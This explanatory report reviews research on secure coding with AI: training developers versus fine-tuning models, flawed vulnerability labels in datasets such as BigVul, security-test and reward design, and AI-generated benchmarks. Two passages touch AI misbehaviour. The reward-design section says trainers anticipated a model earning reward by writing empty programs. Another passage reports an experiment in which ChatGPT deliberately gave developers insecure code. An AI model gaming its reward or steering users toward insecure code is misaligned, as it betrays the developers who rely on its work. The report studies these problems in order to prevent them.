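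In an experiment in *Unintentional Security Flaws in Code* (2024), junior developers tried to complete and secure ten functions without help, used an automated tool to secure five other pieces of code, and then tried the original ten again without the tool. They improved most on input validation and less on integer overflow and memory errors. This suggests that practice with feedback can teach people some kinds of secure coding. However, the comparison group also used a tool, so the experiment doesn't show how much developers would have improved just by repeating the same ten functions.

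Research on code review suggests some of what a useful course would contain. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) found that explicit attack scenarios, practical knowledge and being prompted to look for flaws all affected whether developers noticed them. It recommends training with realistic exercises. Wang and colleagues' results with hints suggest that models benefit from similar material.

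Clear instructions can also help people who work with an AI. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which ChatGPT gave developers deliberately insecure suggestions. Many developers trusted the suggestions, but security prompts and guidelines reduced how often they used the insecure code. This is stronger evidence for giving developers guidance as they work than for a course taken months earlier.

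### The case for keeping people trained

Companies that sell security training argue that developers still have to tell an AI what secure behaviour means in their project and check what it produces. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion, since companies such as KnowBe4 and Secure Code Warrior would lose business if customers decided that only the models needed teaching.

*Insecure by design?*, by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, makes much the same argument. It recommends that developers write prompts with security in mind, handle the output carefully and keep up with new threats. Three of the four authors work at universities or colleges, and the fourth works at Lasso, a security company. They reason that technical measures alone can't solve the problem, because a model's output varies and modern software is complex. This supports human oversight, but it doesn't show that a course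 makes people good at it.

Reviewing AI-written code may also be getting harder. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents let users finish tasks without understanding the code. Training developers to review code therefore helps only if employers give them time to do so.

### Comparing a trained person with a trained model

None of these studies compares training a developer with training a model. Kharma and colleagues trained developers and kept the model fixed, while SecCoderX and SecureVibe changed the model and involved no developers. The results can't be compared directly either, because a fall in the number of weaknesses that two reviewers found in Java back ends is a different measure from SecureVibe's gain in secure working code.

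Even comparing untrained people with untrained models is difficult. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) points out that researchers have no standard method for this and that earlier comparisons contradict one another. In some, people and models started from different instructions, and in one, a single person wrote all the human code. Egli and Balebako suggest that a secure-coding course may be the fair human equivalent of fine-tuning a model on secure code. They built software to run such comparisons, but tested it on existing human code without training anyone.

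A direct comparison would also have to include trained developers working with trained models, because the two kinds of training may correct different flaws. Fine-tuning the model removed SQL injection from the code in Jahromi and colleagues' tests, whereas when Kharma and colleagues trained developers, permissions improved the most proportionally. If that pattern holds, training the model would make the bank's query safe, and training the developer would make them more likely to specify who may run it.

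## The skills that teaching a model secure coding requires

No study or workforce survey seems to have measured what people need to know to teach a model secure coding. The available evidence comes from job advertisements and from the work researchers had to do in published experiments. Inferring skills from an experiment is uncertain, because a paper describes the team's work without showing what each member knew.

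### What employers look for

The most direct evidence of the skills required is Anthropic's *Research Engineer*, an undated job advertisement for a team that uses reinforcement learning to improve the company's models in "secure coding, vulnerability remediation, and other areas of defensive cybersecurity". Anthropic asks for experience in cybersecurity research and machine learning, along with strong software engineering skills, and gives ethical hackers, security engineers and specialists in detecting and responding to attacks as examples of suitable candidates.

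The job includes designing training tasks and getting the work into "production training runs". This is better evidence of deliberate teaching than Veracode's scores, although Anthropic does not say which released models have had such training or how much it helped.

Other advertisements emphasize different skills. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Cybersecurity RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026), a similar post in Zürich, requires both machine-learning experience and security expertise, but lists vulnerability remediation and incident response instead of secure coding. *Member of Technical Staff*, from a company that builds training tasks for AI models, is for experienced security engineers who can design reward functions. OpenAI wants "software engineers first" for its Codex Cyber team and rules out security specialists who only occasionally write code. However, that team builds security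 products, so its needs may differ from those of a team that trains models.

### Choosing and labelling examples

To learn from real flaws, a model needs code correctly labelled as vulnerable or safe. Researchers usually label large collections automatically, by finding a commit (a saved set of changes to a project) that fixed a known vulnerability and labelling the old version of every function it changed as vulnerable. But programmers often change other code in the same commit, so this method can label safe functions as vulnerable.

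*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Zstandard, a data-compression library. One commit fixed a flaw that let the program write past the end of the memory reserved for its output. The commit changed four functions, and BigVul, a widely used dataset, labels all four as vulnerable. Only one of them lacked the necessary size check. The commit only added debugging messages to the other three.

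Finding functions wrongly labeled as vulnerable takes vulnerability analysis. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024), three researchers examined samples of 50 functions labeled as vulnerable. They read the code before and after the fix, the public description of the vulnerability and the developers' discussions, then voted on the labels. The paper also introduces PrimeVul, a cleaner dataset built with two stricter labeling rules. One labels a function as vulnerable only if the commit that fixed the vulnerability changed no other function, and the other checks the changed functions against the public description.

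The table shows the share of functions labeled vulnerable that three audits confirmed as vulnerable. Ding and colleagues took their BigVul and DiverseVul figures from an earlier audit, and the figures for Risse and colleagues come from Zhang and Chen's account.

| Dataset | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Zhang and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25% | 39% | 40% |
| Devign | 24% | 47% | not checked |
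| DiverseVul | 60% | 65% | 56% |
| PrimeVul | 86% or 92%, depending on the rule | not checked | 92% |

Zhang and Chen could not decide about 14% of the BigVul functions and 32% of the DiverseVul functions, so their figures for those datasets may be too low. Even so, the audits agree that PrimeVul is far more reliable than BigVul.

Human labels can be wrong. People had checked the commits in Devign by hand, but Ding and colleagues found that many of them did not fix a vulnerability. The dataset behind SVEN, which researchers also labelled by hand, was 94% accurate but had only 803 vulnerable functions, covering nine types of weakness. Experts also disagree. Zhang and Chen calculate that two earlier teams agreed on 77% of the 70 BigVul functions that both had judged.

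Such errors can enter a model's training. Wu and colleagues chose data for SecCoderX's grader from several public collections that they considered accurate. One was CrossVul, in which only 48% of the functions labeled vulnerable actually were, according to figures Ding and colleagues cite. Wrong labels may therefore explain some of the grader's many false alarms.

The benefit of more accurate labels is less clear. Zhang and Chen retrained five older flaw detectors on corrected labels, and four of the five did better on the corrected tests for both BigVul and DiverseVul. But when the researchers left the relabelled functions out of the BigVul test, four of the five did worse than the detectors trained on the original labels. The researchers trained each version only once and did not test models that write code.

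### Writing security tests

A useful security test has to include the attacks that a real attacker would try. *BaxBench* tests an image-sharing application for cross-site scripting by uploading a malicious web page in place of a picture. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) describe a stronger test that also uploads two SVG files, one of them disguised as a PNG. SVG images can contain scripts, so an application that rejects the web page might still be vulnerable. A tester who knew the definition of cross-site scripting but not this trick would judge such an application secure.

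Human experts can also miss whole types of attack. Another BaxBench application searches files for a piece of text. The experts who tested it checked whether a visitor could read files outside the intended folder, but not whether the program passed the search text to the operating system's command line, where an attacker could use it to run commands.

A test can also report a flaw that is really a bug in the test itself. When Zhang and Chen's AI agent first tried to trigger the Zstandard flaw, its memory checker reported an error. But the faulty write was in the agent's own test program, and no Zstandard code had run, so the agent had to replace the test.

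### Designing rewards

Reinforcement learning requires someone who can foresee how a model might earn a reward without doing the job. Wu and colleagues, for example, anticipated that a model might earn it by writing empty programs. They compared answers with the model's original code because writing thorough tests for so many tasks would have cost too much, commercial models were too expensive to use as judges, and open models were too unreliable.

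The trainer also has to understand what the training algorithm can learn from. Wang and colleagues discarded a task's attempts if they had all received the same reward, because there was no better attempt to reinforce. They also discarded the attempts if none had earned a positive reward, because even the best one had failed and shouldn't be reinforced.

Fine-tuning can take less machine-learning skill. Jahromi and colleagues trained three of their four models through OpenAI's and Google's online services. But they still had to notice that Gemini learned poorly from five passes through the examples and increase the number to 30. A less experienced team might have concluded that fine-tuning does not work on Gemini.

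### Checking that the code still works

Functional tests need as much care as security tests, and writing them well is an ordinary software engineering skill. One BaxBench application joins pictures into an animation and lets the user choose how long each picture stays on screen. Its human-written test read the duration in milliseconds but treated the number as seconds. Von Arx and colleagues, who found the mistake, reported that only a few programs passed the test, and that those programs had set the duration incorrectly. A model rewarded by this test would have learned to make the same mistake.

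Engineers also have to get the code running. To audit old vulnerabilities, Zhang and Chen's agent had to recover past versions of each project, along with the compilers and other software those versions depended on. Training on whole projects requires similar work, because every attempt needs a working copy of the project to run the tests in.

### Telling a real gain from chance

A coding agent can write secure code on one attempt and insecure code on the next, so a small experiment can easily suggest an improvement that isn't real. Guo and colleagues measured how often agents repeated a weakness in new sessions after fixing it. Compared with sessions without the earlier fix, Codex repeated the weakness 5.2 percentage points less often, Claude Code 1.9 points less often, and Qwen Code 3.8 points more often. No agent had saved anything about the fix, so all three differences were due to chance.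 A team that tested only Codex could have mistakenly reported a five-point gain.

Guo and colleagues avoided this error by comparing repeated runs task by task and using a bootstrap, which recalculates the average many times on random samples of the data to show how much it could vary. The bootstrap range for the combined result included zero.

The choice of measure also matters. In Zhang and Chen's combined dataset, 97% of the functions are labelled safe, so a detector that never flagged anything would be 97% accurate. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) claims that when tests pair a flawed function with its repaired version, the score depends more on how often a model flags code than on how well it tells the two versions apart.

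### Judging access rules and business logic

Some decisions depend on what the application is for. One of BaxBench's applications lets visitors register and log in. When von Arx and colleagues had GPT-5 write new tests for it, one test required visitors to be logged in before they could register. GPT-5 had followed the specification, whose login requirement technically applied to every page. The specification was wrong, as anyone who has opened an online account would know.

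A company's own rules are harder for a model to guess. The bank's query, for example, doesn't show whether a branch manager may see the balances of customers at another branch. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) distinguishes between finding general information that might help a model and telling it which security properties a particular task requires. It also notes that benchmarks such as CWEval and BaxBench test for requirements that they never give to the model. In real work, somebody who knows the application has to supply these requirements, as the developers in Kharma and colleagues' trial learned to do.

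### A laboratory and a company

The table summarises these kinds of work and shows which of them a company would also need for an instruction file. None of these studies followed a company writing such a file, so the last column is an inference.

| Work | Main skill | Study that shows the need | Needed for an instruction file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and labelling examples | Vulnerability analysis | Ding and colleagues | Only to choose which flaws to cover |
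| Writing security tests | Knowledge of attacks | von Arx and colleagues | Yes |
| Designing rewards | Machine learning | Wu and colleagues | No |
| Checking that code works | Software engineering | von Arx and colleagues | Yes |
| Telling gains from chance | Statistics | Guo and colleagues | Yes |
| Judging access rules | Knowledge of the application | *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* | Yes, more than in a laboratory |

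A laboratory that changes a model's weights needs all six skills, as well as the weights and the hardware. Wang and colleagues used eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips, and hundreds of tasks with both functional and security tests. Customers can't always pay to have a model trained. For example, OpenAI still offered no fine-tuning for GPT-5 in November 2026.

Writing an instruction file requires no machine learning, and employers do not seem to treat this kind of writing as a separate profession. *Prompt Engineer* (2025) analysed 20,662 LinkedIn job postings for five data and AI roles, found only 72 for prompt engineers, and concluded that writing prompts is a skill useful in many jobs. The postings date from April 2025, before coding agents were common, but a company's developers still seem the natural people to write the file because they know the application. They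 would need time to do it well. Bappy and colleagues argue that employers must invest deliberately in security-aware use of AI, because some of their participants described workplaces that adopted the tools faster than they developed ways to review the code.

Finding out whether the file works is harder than writing it. Guo and colleagues' restated principles reduced the rate of a certain weakness from 27.5% of runs to 16.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement that large, a company would need about 230 runs with its file and 230 without it, by a standard calculation that treats every run as independent. It would need about 6,300 of each to have the same chance of detecting the effect of the general security reminder, which reduced the rate only to 25.3%. A company that tries its file on ten tasks will therefore learn very little about whether the file helps.

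The company also needs tasks with security tests, but it may already have some. Guo and colleagues note that when developers fix a vulnerability, they often add a test that reproduces the attack. A company could remove an old fix, ask the agent to rebuild the feature and run that test, much as the SusVibes researchers did with open-source projects.

### What a secure-coding instructor can contribute

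People who teach secure coding know the common weaknesses, the attacks that exploit them and the usual defences. This would help them choose examples, suggest attacks for security tests and notice when a model's attempted fix leaves a flaw in place. They may also know which mistakes programmers tend to make, which is useful because models learned from programmers' code.

However, much of an instructor's work is explaining security to people, and models probably need this least because they can often explain the flaws in their own code. Guo and colleagues' restated principles suggest that an instructor used to human students would have to learn to write down where each check belongs, what it must reject and what it must still allow.

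Secure-coding instructors do not normally design rewards, run thousands of automated tests or calculate whether a difference is due to chance. An outside instructor also does not know who is allowed to see an account balance at a particular bank. An instructor could probably write a good instruction file with the bank's developers if someone on the team could test it properly. In a laboratory, the instructor would be a useful security specialist on a team that also had machine-learning researchers and engineers.

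### How much of the work AI can do

AI models already do some of the work that seems to require these skills. They wrote SecureVibe's training examples and the functional tests for Jahromi and colleagues. AutoBaxBuilder goes further by generating complete tasks for testing secure coding.

GPT-5 invents a web application and writes its specification. Four models then write programs that meet the specification, and GPT-5 writes functional tests for them. If a program fails a test, the fault could be in the program or the test, so GPT-5 compares results across all the programs before deciding which to correct.

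GPT-5 next looks for possible vulnerabilities and writes an attack for each. To check an attack, it makes a second version of one of the programs, adding the vulnerability if the program was secure or removing it if the program was vulnerable. It works from a description of the vulnerability, without access to the attack's code, which makes it harder to tailor the program to the attack. AutoBaxBuilder keeps the attack only if it succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the secure one.

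Generating a new application with AI takes about two hours and costs less than $4. A person spends 15 minutes checking it instead of three hours writing it. Von Arx and colleagues made 40 applications this way and published them as AutoBaxBench. Wang and colleagues then used its AI-generated tests to train SecureVibe, a model that learned to write more secure code as a result.

To check the quality of AutoBaxBuilder's tests, von Arx and colleagues had it write new ones for BaxBench's 28 applications. One researcher audited all 71 resulting attacks by hand and found only one unsound. In six applications, the new attacks covered more types of weakness than the human-written ones. They included the command-line attack on the file search that the experts had missed.

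Von Arx and colleagues also found gaps in the attacks GPT-5 generated. Of 2,227 working programs, 164 passed these attacks but failed the human-written ones. The most common reason was that BaxBench checked the database for passwords stored as plain text, which GPT-5 never suggested doing. GPT-5's tests for overload were also unreliable. They often sent many requests at once and treated rising memory use as a vulnerability, although any busy server needs more memory. The researchers left overload vulnerabilities out of their main results.

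Four experts then reviewed the tests for 12 applications. They rated 97% of the attacks as sound and 98% of the functional tests as correctly written. On average, they thought 71% of the attacks covered the targeted weakness thoroughly, but they agreed on this for only 23% of the attacks. Running an attack shows whether it works on a given program, but deciding how many other attacks to try still required human judgment, and the experts did not share a standard.

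Zhang and Chen automated the labelling in a similar way. Their agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, tried to trigger the flaw in each of 35,849 functions labelled as vulnerable. This took about 20 minutes for each function and cost about $60,000 in total, or less than $2 per function. Earlier audits had often covered only 50 to 100 functions per dataset.

The two researchers reviewed 581 of the agent's decisions without knowing what it had decided, and the evidence supported 545 of them. In one error, the agent blamed a function for a fault that occurred before the function received any data. In another, it cleared a function that did contain an overflow. The agent relied on rules that the researchers had written. For example, it could clear a function after a failed attack only if it showed that the attack had run the disputed line of code and that the agent's tools could have detected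 the flaw. Since the reviewers had helped write these rules, they may have been more likely than outsiders to accept the results.

These studies suggest that AI can produce much of the tests and labels needed, especially where running the code gives a clear answer. People still set the rules, decided which results to trust and looked for what the models had missed. This takes less time than writing everything by hand, but it may need just as much expertise. For example, a reviewer has to know that plain-text passwords are a security risk to notice that no test checks for them.

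This division of labour may not last, since GPT-5 is now more than a year old and newer models might find more of the missing attacks. Human experts are not a perfect standard either, as AutoBaxBuilder exposed errors in their tests. None of these studies compared a model trained on human-checked tests with one trained on unchecked tests, so it is not yet known how much human review improves what a model learns.
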